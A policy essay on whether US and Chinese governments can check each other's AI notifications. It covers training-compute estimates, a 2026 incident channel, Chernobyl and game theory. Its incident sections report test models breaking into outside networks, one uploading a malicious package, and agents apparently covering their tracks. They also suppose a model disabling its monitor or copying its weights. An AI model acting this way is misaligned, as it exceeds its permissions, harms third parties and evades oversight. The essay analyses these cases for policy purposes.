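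Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If the share for V3 was a fifth, the whole project took about 14 million chip-hours. The 2,048 chips could have done that in a little over nine months, so even a generous allowance for experiments does not prove that DeepSeek had more chips.

Other evidence suggests that it did. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021. Only four other companies in China had that many at the time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.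 Patel and colleagues put total server spending at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the figure in the headlines.

R1, a model DeepSeek built on V3, caused similar confusion. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek had trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 Hopper chips. DeepSeek later wrote in Nature that the training used 512 H800s and cost $294,000, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Both accounts could be nearly right if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in total and used 512 of them to train R1. The company also disclosed that it had used A100s in its preparations.

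A notification could mislead in the same way even if its numbers were accurate. If a government announced "a training run of 2.8 million chip-hours", the receiver might assume that the figure covered the whole project or all of the developer's hardware.

### What the 2026 leak changed

In July 2026, a transcript of Liang Wenfeng's May meeting with investors spread across the Chinese internet. In it, he put DeepSeek's computing capacity at about 20,000 H100-equivalents, much of it added in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

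The transcript is probably genuine. In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, 李 and 温 (2026) reported for China's National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript. Bloomberg could not verify it, but in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had suspended its next fundraising round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang.

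The numbers are less reliable than the transcript itself. The Chinese business site Huxiu, which published the transcript, warned that speech-recognition software had produced it and that figures might be wrong. Huxiu's summary gives the 20,000 as DeepSeek's capacity, but the same article's short description gives it as China's.

Liang's figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Patel and colleagues. The 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s they credited to DeepSeek in January 2025 would alone make 20,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves no room for a large addition in spring 2026. Either their estimate was too high, or Liang left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer, or he understated his capacity to investors he wanted to fund its expansion. The leak makes it somewhat more believable that DeepSeek trained V3 on little hardware, but the outside estimates still cannot establish how much it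 had.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights another remark by Liang, who said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that bigger competitors needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". A rival that relied on export records would miss chips obtained that way.

Liang counted the 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest. Cunningham finds this reasonable for serving users. For training a frontier model, he estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, so the 16,000 would equal only 1,600 to 2,000. A declaration of computing capacity could therefore be accurate for serving users but about 2 to 2.5 times too high for training.

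### Other Chinese claims

DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used some of them in training. Cunningham points out that "training" covers several stages. By his calculations, 16,000 Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but this does not show that DeepSeek used them for the main stage. Testing V4 cannot show this either, because no one can tell from a model's answers which company made the chips it was trained on.

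The Chinese delivery company Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Only about 48 billion of these parameters are active at a time, and Meituan reported more than 35 trillion training tokens, so the formula used for V3 gives about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips could have done that many operations in about 33 days.

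He inferred the type of chip from Meituan's complaint that its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That ruled out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, which have more, and suggested the 910B or something similar.

Meituan's claim is harder to test than DeepSeek's because the company did not say how long the run took. Without the chip-hours, nobody can calculate how fast each chip must have worked and check whether that speed is possible. Cunningham had to assume a speed to calculate the time, so his estimate of 33 days shows only that Meituan could have done what it said.

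### Why ability does not reveal computing

A rival cannot work out with any precision how much computing went into a model by testing how good it is, because better training methods can produce the same performance with less computing.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They fitted the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of the training methods. The constant k measures how much extra computing helps. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

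The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama family Ho and colleagues used to estimate k. Suppose a rival tests a new model and finds it as good as one trained with 10²⁶ operations a year earlier. The central estimate for the new model is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but the range runs from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. The rival may also not know which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because the computing used to produce those outputs would have distorted the result.

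Individual models can differ greatly from the average. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which had taken 30.84 million hours on H100s. That is eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 used, although Meta had released its model only five months earlier. At a sixfold yearly improvement, five months should have roughly halved the chip-hours needed. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures for this reason, but Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage over a smaller Llama model to better design.

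A release is weak evidence that a developer omitted a notification, because even a frontier-class model may fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Western commentators have called frontier-class, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that this is not unusual. Cunningham's estimate itself relies on LongCat's number of training tokens, because K3's developer has not published its own.

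Washington can check Beijing's models more easily than Beijing can check Washington's, though the reverse is true of buildings. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so American experts can check the size of its models, while leading American developers keep their weights secret. Liang told his investors that the largest model in the world had about 800 billion active parameters, but a Chinese official could not confirm that from the outside without access to the weights.

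### Supercomputers that the ranking left out

Scientific papers can reveal hardware that a country has not announced. The Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, relies largely on operators to submit their own test results. In June 2022 it listed an American machine, Frontier, as the first to exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, a speed known as exascale, and China had submitted no comparable result.

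Yet Chinese scientists had already described such a machine. In the 2021 paper *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, Liu and colleagues reported a calculation on a new Sunway supercomputer with about 42 million processor cores. The calculation ran at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but it used 32-bit numbers, and the ranking uses 64-bit ones. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, a top supercomputing award. The following year, in *BaGuaLu*, Ma and colleagues described using more than 37 million cores of the same machine to test software for training very large AI models. Outside experts also credit China with a second exascale machine, Tianhe-3, though the evidence for it is weaker.

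The ranking was voluntary, so China did not break a promise by staying out of it, as it would by leaving a machine out of an agreed notification. But the case shows how a secret can come out because the people involved want credit for their work. To win the prize, the scientists had to say how large the machine was and how fast it had run. The wish for credit may also have influenced DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues complained that the first paper on R1 left out how much computing the model had used. The version in Nature included this information.

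This kind of exposure is slow and incomplete. The papers appeared only after the machine was running, and described only what their authors chose to include. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and a government that wanted to hide a project could forbid publication.

### Does the prospect of exposure deter lying?

A release that exposes a concealed model comes too late to prevent most of the harm that notification is meant to avert. If a government conceals a model in March and uses it to break into a rival's power grid in May, a public release in September reveals the model only after the attack.

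The prospect of exposure can still discourage a lie. If being caught would harm a government five times as much as the lie would benefit it, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 20%. That chance also grows with each false notice. If each one independently had a 10% chance of coming to light, a government that sent one would probably get away with it, but a government that sent ten would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. Its rival would then have reason to doubt all its other notices, including a true one about an accident.

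Later releases can expose only lies that they clearly contradict. A government would run a real risk if it misstated the size of a model whose developer publishes the weights, or denied an ability that anyone could demonstrate after release. It would run very little risk if it reported half the actual number of operations, because the V3 check would not detect that even with the published weights, chip-hours and token count.

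Later exposure also deters a government from lying only if it cares about the future of the relationship. A government that expected a single model to give it a decisive lead, or thought that war was coming, would have little reason to worry about its reputation a year later. Moscow kept up its story about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, although the Americans had pictures of the building throughout.

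A rival that accuses too quickly also risks its reputation. Anyone who claimed in January 2025 that V3 was too good to have been trained with the computing DeepSeek reported would have had no proof, and might have mistaken good engineering for hidden chips. A government in that position would do better to ask for the missing figures, such as the chip-hours used in earlier experiments, before calling the notification false.

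## Can a government check an alert about an AI incident?

An alert is a notification that an incident has happened or is still happening. A government that receives one may have to decide within hours whether it is under attack, so it cannot wait for a model's release to test the sender's claims. If it has its own records, it can check some parts of the alert quickly. It will most want to know whether the incident was an accident, but that is much harder to check.

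### From a proposal to a channel

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

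On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) quoted him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". The article's headline, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, attributes the proposal to both countries, but Bessent described it as American. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

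Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentence, with "AI" instead of "SI". In both texts, the governments also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

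In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents.

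Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

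| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed; next exchange "by November" | Agreed; next exchange "in November" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Use of the channel | Prompt alerts about serious incidents | Not specified |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Not in the September list |
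| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI |
| Definition of an incident | None published | None published |
| Checking of alerts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### What the two governments have not settled

The governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither of the September texts obliges them to use it, so a government could stay silent about an incident without violating either text. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement, by contrast, obliged each superpower to report certain incidents immediately.

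The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The terminology could also cause trouble, because American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and someone who took the term literally could argue that a break-in by an ordinary model was not a super intelligence incident.

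There is no clear public evidence that the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions a session. Officials may have met privately or counted the summit itself as the dialogue. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

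China's public statements suggest that it wants the talks to continue. Its foreign minister said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Two days later, a ministry spokesman called exchanges with the United States an important path towards "AI for good", though he wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An arrangement between the two countries may therefore be the most that both will accept for now.

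The receiving government also has to answer the call. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and could not get through. Lim and Kok cite this as part of a patchy record for direct lines between the two countries. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the new mechanism was easy to achieve, but that the question was whether the governments would use it effectively. He also pointed out that it does not involve private companies, which are usually the first to know that one of their models has misbehaved.

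### Incidents that leave traces with other people

When an AI model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may have evidence that the developer does not control. Models did this several times in 2026 during tests of their hacking abilities. In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice network, which should have no connection to the outside world.

Anthropic disclosed four failures of this kind between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems around them were real and carried on with their tasks. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that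 a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

If a government sent an alert about one of these break-ins, the victim could check the alert against its own logs. A typical server log records the time of each connection, the internet address it came from, the account it used and the files it requested. More detailed logs also record the commands the intruder ran. If the alert said that a model had entered through a particular account at 14:05 and copied three files, an engineer might confirm this within minutes.

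The malicious package would be even easier to check. The repository would normally have a record of which account uploaded it and when, and anyone who had downloaded the package would have a copy to examine. A foreign government could get this evidence without asking the developer.

A government can have a record of an intrusion without noticing it. The State Department received the visa applications from Anthropic's model but did not know where they came from until Anthropic told it. An unfinished form looks much the same whether a person or a model abandoned it. An alert helps because the victim then knows which records to look at.

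Delay makes the check harder, because many organisations delete detailed logs after a few months to save storage. If an alert arrives five months after the event, as in the visa case, the victim may no longer be able to confirm it. An intruder can also delete logs. Lim and Kok describe how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to an earlier Straits Times headline that they link to, the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

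The logs are better for confirming the events reported in an alert than for ruling out anything worse. OpenAI said one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. To check that, Australian officials would need complete logs of everything the model could have reached, because it might have accessed those records during any hour missing from the logs.

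The Australian case also shows a gap in a channel with only two members. An American model entered an Australian system, so neither the United States nor China was the victim. The September texts do not specify whether such an incident would call for an alert to China, and Australia is not part of the channel.

### Incidents that stay inside a laboratory

Many serious incidents would leave no evidence outside the company that developed the model. For example, a model might switch off the software that monitors it, or copy its own weights to another server in the same building. Only the developer would have the logs, and satellite images of the data centre would show no change.

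A foreign government might still want to know, because its own developers could run into the same problem. If the alert explains how the failure happened, the receiver's engineers can check it by trying to reproduce the failure in their own models. If they succeed, they have good reason to believe that the failure is possible, though not that it happened as described. If they don't, the cause may be a difference between the models.

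This kind of check requires more detail than a government will want to give. Instructions for reproducing a failure may also show others how to cause one, and they may reveal how a leading developer trains its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that the two countries could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges would be easier to agree on, but an alert limited to that information might be too vague to test.

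An omission of this kind would be almost impossible to detect without an insider. Elmgren and Koh's definition of a notifiable incident covers only emergencies, so it would exclude most of these cases. This narrows the agreement, but it also means that fewer of the incidents it covers would be invisible to outsiders.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is the best-known case of a foreign instrument revealing an accident before the responsible government did. Two days later, at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, a radiation alarm went off when a worker walked past a detector. The staff first suspected a leak from their own reactor. But other Swedish stations were also measuring high radiation, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to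 a damaged reactor rather than a bomb test.

Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. At nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a short statement that an accident had happened at Chernobyl.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident if the radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply details such as the known or assumed cause, the composition of the release, and the weather.

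The convention does not send inspectors to check these notices, but other countries' radiation monitors can partly verify them. An agreement on AI incidents could copy the convention's basic rule by requiring an alert whenever a model's actions reached, or might reach, computers in another country. That would cover a break-in at a foreign company but not a failure confined to the laboratory's own network. Like the nuclear rule, it would focus on events that others might have evidence of.

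The comparison is weaker for tracing the source. Radioactive dust travels with the wind, so scientists can use weather records to work out where it came from. An AI intruder can choose its route, for example through a rented server in Brazil and an account stolen in Poland, so the address in the victim's log may not show where the model was running. Radiation also reaches instruments in many countries at once, whereas an intrusion may leave traces only at a company that would rather not disclose that it was hacked.

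Governments do not always admit to a radioactive release, even when other countries detect it. In autumn 2017, when the convention had been in force for 31 years, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Analysts traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant called Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government has admitted to the release.

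Foreign governments also could not use their instruments to learn why the Chernobyl reactor had exploded. They detected the fallout within days, but relied on the Soviet Union, which had built the reactor, to explain the cause. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts gave a long account that put most of the blame on the operators. An international group of nuclear safety advisers largely accepted this account, then revised its report in 1992 to give much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

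After Chernobyl, other governments did not have to wonder whether Moscow had caused the accident on purpose, because states do not destroy their own power stations to contaminate other countries. But states often break into one another's computers, so a government that receives an alert about an AI incident may have to consider whether the incident was deliberate.

### Accident or attack?

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche worried that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an AI agent from country A gets into the control systems of a power company in country B and copies the company's network plans. When B discovers this, A sends an alert saying that a model escaped during a test. B must decide whether that is true or whether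 A's intelligence service sent the agent and is now using a supposed escape as an excuse.

B could look at several kinds of evidence.

- **The target.** A model that has strayed from a test is likely to attack something that resembles its task, as the real visa form resembled the practice copy. A power company's network plans are what a spy would want, but they might also resemble the target in a realistic test.
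- **The behaviour.** A spy usually hides. But if the reports about Hugging Face are right, AI agents may try to cover their tracks without a government telling them to, so concealment proves little.
- **The developer's records.** These should include the instructions the model received, its written reasoning and every command it ran. If the commands and times match B's logs, the records probably describe the same intrusion. But an intelligence service that carried out the attack would know the commands too, and could write a false set of instructions to go with them.
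- **The aftermath.** An honest government would be expected to stop the model, help with repairs and explain the mistake. A dishonest one could do all this after it had copied what it wanted.

The developer's records are the most informative of these, but A could deceive B even with genuine records. It could set up a real test, truthfully tell the model that it was taking part in an exercise, and deliberately leave the network connected to the internet. B would have to find out whether somebody had left it connected on purpose, and computer logs are unlikely to show that.

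The timing of an alert may be better evidence. Suppose B initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If 90% of governments would send an alert after a real accident, and 60% would send one to excuse an attack that had been discovered, the alert raises B's estimate of the chance of an accident only to 60%. Now suppose the alert arrives before B has noticed anything. If 40% of governments would send one that early after a real accident, but only 5% of attackers would, B's estimate rises to about 89%. These percentages are invented, but the difference is realistic because an attacker who has not been caught has little reason to send an alert.

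A government can send an early alert only if the developer notices the incident and reports it to the government quickly. A government that learned of an accident five months late could be honest and still seem to be making excuses.

The Belgrade bombing shows how hard it is to prove an accident afterwards. The United States said that its planners had used faulty maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. It apologised, sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain, and paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. The Chinese government never accepted the explanation, but the two countries did not go to war over the bombing. Whether it was deliberate is still disputed in China.

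### Acting on an alert without believing the excuse

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it starts from vulnerabilities they share. He is right that B can use the technical details in an alert without trusting A. If A says which servers its model entered and which passwords it used, B can disable the accounts that use those passwords, whatever it thinks of A's motives. B should still check the details in its own logs first, since a hostile government could send a false alert to make B disconnect a system that was working normally.

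An alert can also contain a claim that B can test. If A says it switched the model off at noon, the intrusion should stop at noon. If B's logs show the same activity continuing into the afternoon, either A lied or it has lost control of the model, and B needs to know quickly in both cases. If the activity stops, B has some evidence that A can control the model and does not want to go further, though a copy could be dormant elsewhere.

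B can reduce what A gains from blaming a runaway model by asking for the same things whether or not B believes the intrusion was an accident: an end to the activity, a list of what the model took, and payment for the damage. This works well for money and repairs but poorly for espionage, because A can promise to delete the stolen plans and B cannot confirm that it did.

The excuse will also become less convincing each time A uses it. After the first escape, B might accept that a test had gone wrong. If a third model escaped from A's laboratories and again ended up in B's power grid, B could reasonably hold A responsible even if all three escapes were accidents, because A would have known after the first that its tests were not properly sealed.

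## What is a notification worth when no rival can check it?

A government that receives an alert about a break-in can at least search its own logs. Other AI events happen entirely inside a company or a ministry and leave no reliable trace elsewhere, so a rival has only the sender's word for them.

### Events with no outside trace

A better algorithm is probably the hardest advance for a rival to see. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, the discovery may amount to a few pages of code, and the data centre looks the same. A rival can't expect to read about it in a journal either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulated AI races, describes how AI research went from very open to much more secretive within several years.

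When a developer finds a dangerous ability in testing, outsiders don't learn of it until the developer discloses it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Anyone who tested that version would have learned little about the abilities that caused the alarm in April. If Anthropic had not announced what Mythos could do, Beijing might not have known there was anything to ask about.

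When a company deploys a model only internally, outsiders have no product to test. A company that uses a model for its own research also runs the same chips in much the same way as a company that serves customers.

Stealing a model leaves the original file in place, so even the victim may not notice. *Strategic Insights* counts the theft of an AI system or of critical algorithmic secrets among the most likely triggers of a major war, conventional or nuclear, late in an AI race.

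Outsiders also cannot see whether a state is following a rule about who makes military decisions. Even the scope of the Shenzhen understanding is uncertain. According to AsiaOne, Bessent applied it to "any military decisions" the technology makes, but in the same interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation", which is a much narrower rule. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

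A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a computer chose to fire it. Even an observer in the command post who saw an officer approve every recommendation within two seconds might not know whether the officer was deciding anything. The software and procedures are better evidence, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal which models they use in security work and for what tasks.

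### When words alone carry information

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that a signal is a statement of intent that is easy to make, whereas an index is evidence of a state's likely behaviour that is hard to fake, either because faking it would take too many resources or because it is too much a part of the state's make-up. A company's notice that it has paused training is a signal, while a data hall going cold is closer to an index.

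Economists call such statements cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". They argue that it can be informative even between people who lie whenever they benefit from it. Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If a demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer should ignore what she says about her ability.

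A government whose model has been copied by a criminal gang resembles the first applicant. It wants its rival to help stop the thieves, and it would gain little by inventing the theft. The two governments already recognise this shared interest. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups. But if the suspected thief is the rival, the notice is an accusation, which the rival would deny whether or not it was guilty.

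MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk sets out the two extremes. A sender can reveal everything if its interests match the receiver's, and nothing if its gain is always the receiver's loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that between these extremes, a sender who wants to mislead the receiver a little can still convey the truth, but only vaguely.

Suppose government A knows how well its newest model can break into networks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its rival B considers every score equally likely. A wants B to overestimate the score by 10 points, so that B will hesitate to provoke A. A does not want B to overestimate it by much more, because B might panic.

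An exact score would be useless to B. If B believed A's figures, A would add 10 points, and if B then subtracted 10, A would add 20. But A can truthfully send one of two vague notices, "below 30" or "above 30". B will assume a score in the middle of the range, either 15 or 65. If the true score is 20, A would like B to believe 30. The truthful notice leads B to assume 15, which is much closer to 30 than the 65 B would assume from the false one. If the true score is 40, A would like B to believe 50, and the truthful notice again leads B to assume a score closer to the one A wants.

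If A wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, it could truthfully use three ranges instead of two. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, B should ignore its notices. Governments that exchange test results they cannot check may therefore learn more from broad categories than from precise scores.

### Announcing a plan

A notice about a plan raises a further problem, because the sender can change its mind. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the receiver believes it, the sender has a reason to carry out the plan.

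The table applies two of their games to a notice that A will pause training. The numbers show how much A values each outcome.

| Outcome | A would rather race ahead alone | A would rather pause together |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 7 | 9 |
| A trains, B pauses | 8 | 8 |
| Both train | 6 | 7 |
| A pauses, B trains | 5 | 0 |

If A would rather race ahead alone, it does better by training, whatever B does, so its notice fails both tests. If A would rather pause together, the notice is self-committing, because when A expects B to respond by pausing, A gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But the notice is still not self-signalling, because even if A distrusted B and had decided to keep training, it would want B to pause so that it got 8 instead of 7.

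The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a message is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would help a good deal anyway. They may be right about two hunters deciding what to hunt, as in the original game, but two governments have more to lose if talking doesn't help.

The understanding on military AI is also a notice about a plan. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar statement from 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each had its own reasons to favor the rule. If the same is true of other military decisions, B can believe that A will follow the rule, but mainly because of what B already knows about A's interests, so the notice adds little. B would have to reconsider that belief if A came to think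 that automated forces could win a battle by reacting faster than any officer.

### Paying to be believed

A government with a reason to lie can try to make its notice more credible by making it costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that real cases do not always follow this logic.

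Tying hands is difficult when nobody can see the event. Voters cannot punish a leader for secretly restarting a training run, and they may never hear of a promise the leader made through a private channel. Even if they found out, they might not mind. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival.

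Making an unrecoverable sacrifice to show good intentions does not solve the problem either. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it had the lead, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifice. They see more promise in a deposit that a government would recover only if it kept its word, but someone would still have to establish whether it had.

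Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A government that stopped its largest training run before its rival had promised anything would be taking such a risk. But unless the rival can see that the run has stopped, it has only the government's claim to go on.

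An honest government may also decide that sending the signal would do it too much harm. Yoder notes that many reassuring gestures leave the sender more vulnerable to third parties. For example, if Washington paused training to reassure Beijing, American developers might lose ground to those in other countries.

Some messages are more believable than others even when the sender makes no deliberate sacrifice to back them. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that a private threat can convey information because the sender makes it knowing that it may damage relations. The same reasoning should apply to admissions. A government that admits its model escaped invites complaints and demands for compensation, while one that announces a pause mostly earns praise. A rival should therefore be quicker to believe the admission, as long as the sender is not using it to excuse an attack.

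Keeping a secret can also harm the state that keeps it. *Costly Concealment* (2022) models a state that pretends to be friendly while planning to exploit its rival. To prevent leaks, the state must monitor its officials and restrict what they tell one another, which makes its policies worse. A government that faked a pause in training would have to monitor and restrict the engineers still training the model in the same way. A government's notice of a pause therefore deserves more belief if secrets in its country tend to leak.

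### How much should a notice of a pause change a rival's mind?

Suppose B thinks, before hearing anything, that there is a 50% chance A has paused training. If A has paused, there is a 95% chance it will announce the pause. If it has not, there is a 90% chance it will falsely announce one, hoping that B will slow down. These numbers are invented, but they fit a notice that both honest and dishonest governments want to send.

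In 200 such cases, A has paused in 100 and announces it in 95 of them. In the other 100, A is still training but announces a pause in 90. B hears 185 announcements, of which 95 are true, so an announcement raises B's confidence that the pause is real only from 50% to 51%.

Now suppose B can also search for evidence, and that this search exposes 80% of pretenders but wrongly flags 5% of governments that have paused. The table shows what B should believe if it finds nothing.

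| Situation | True announcements left | False announcements left | Belief that the pause is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Notice and a search that exposes 20% of pretenders | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| Notice and a search that exposes 80% of pretenders | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| The same search, when fear of exposure also halves the number of pretenders who announce | 90 | 9 | 91% |

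Most of the increase comes from the search, which has to be good. Present methods would probably fall well short of 80% for a pause, since outsiders could confirm almost nothing about the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

Silence can change B's belief more than a notice does. In the original example, A says nothing in 15 of the 200 cases and has paused in only 5 of those, so silence lowers B's belief in a pause from 50% to 33%. Silence has this effect only if B expects an honest government to announce its pauses, which is one reason to agree in advance on what each side will announce.

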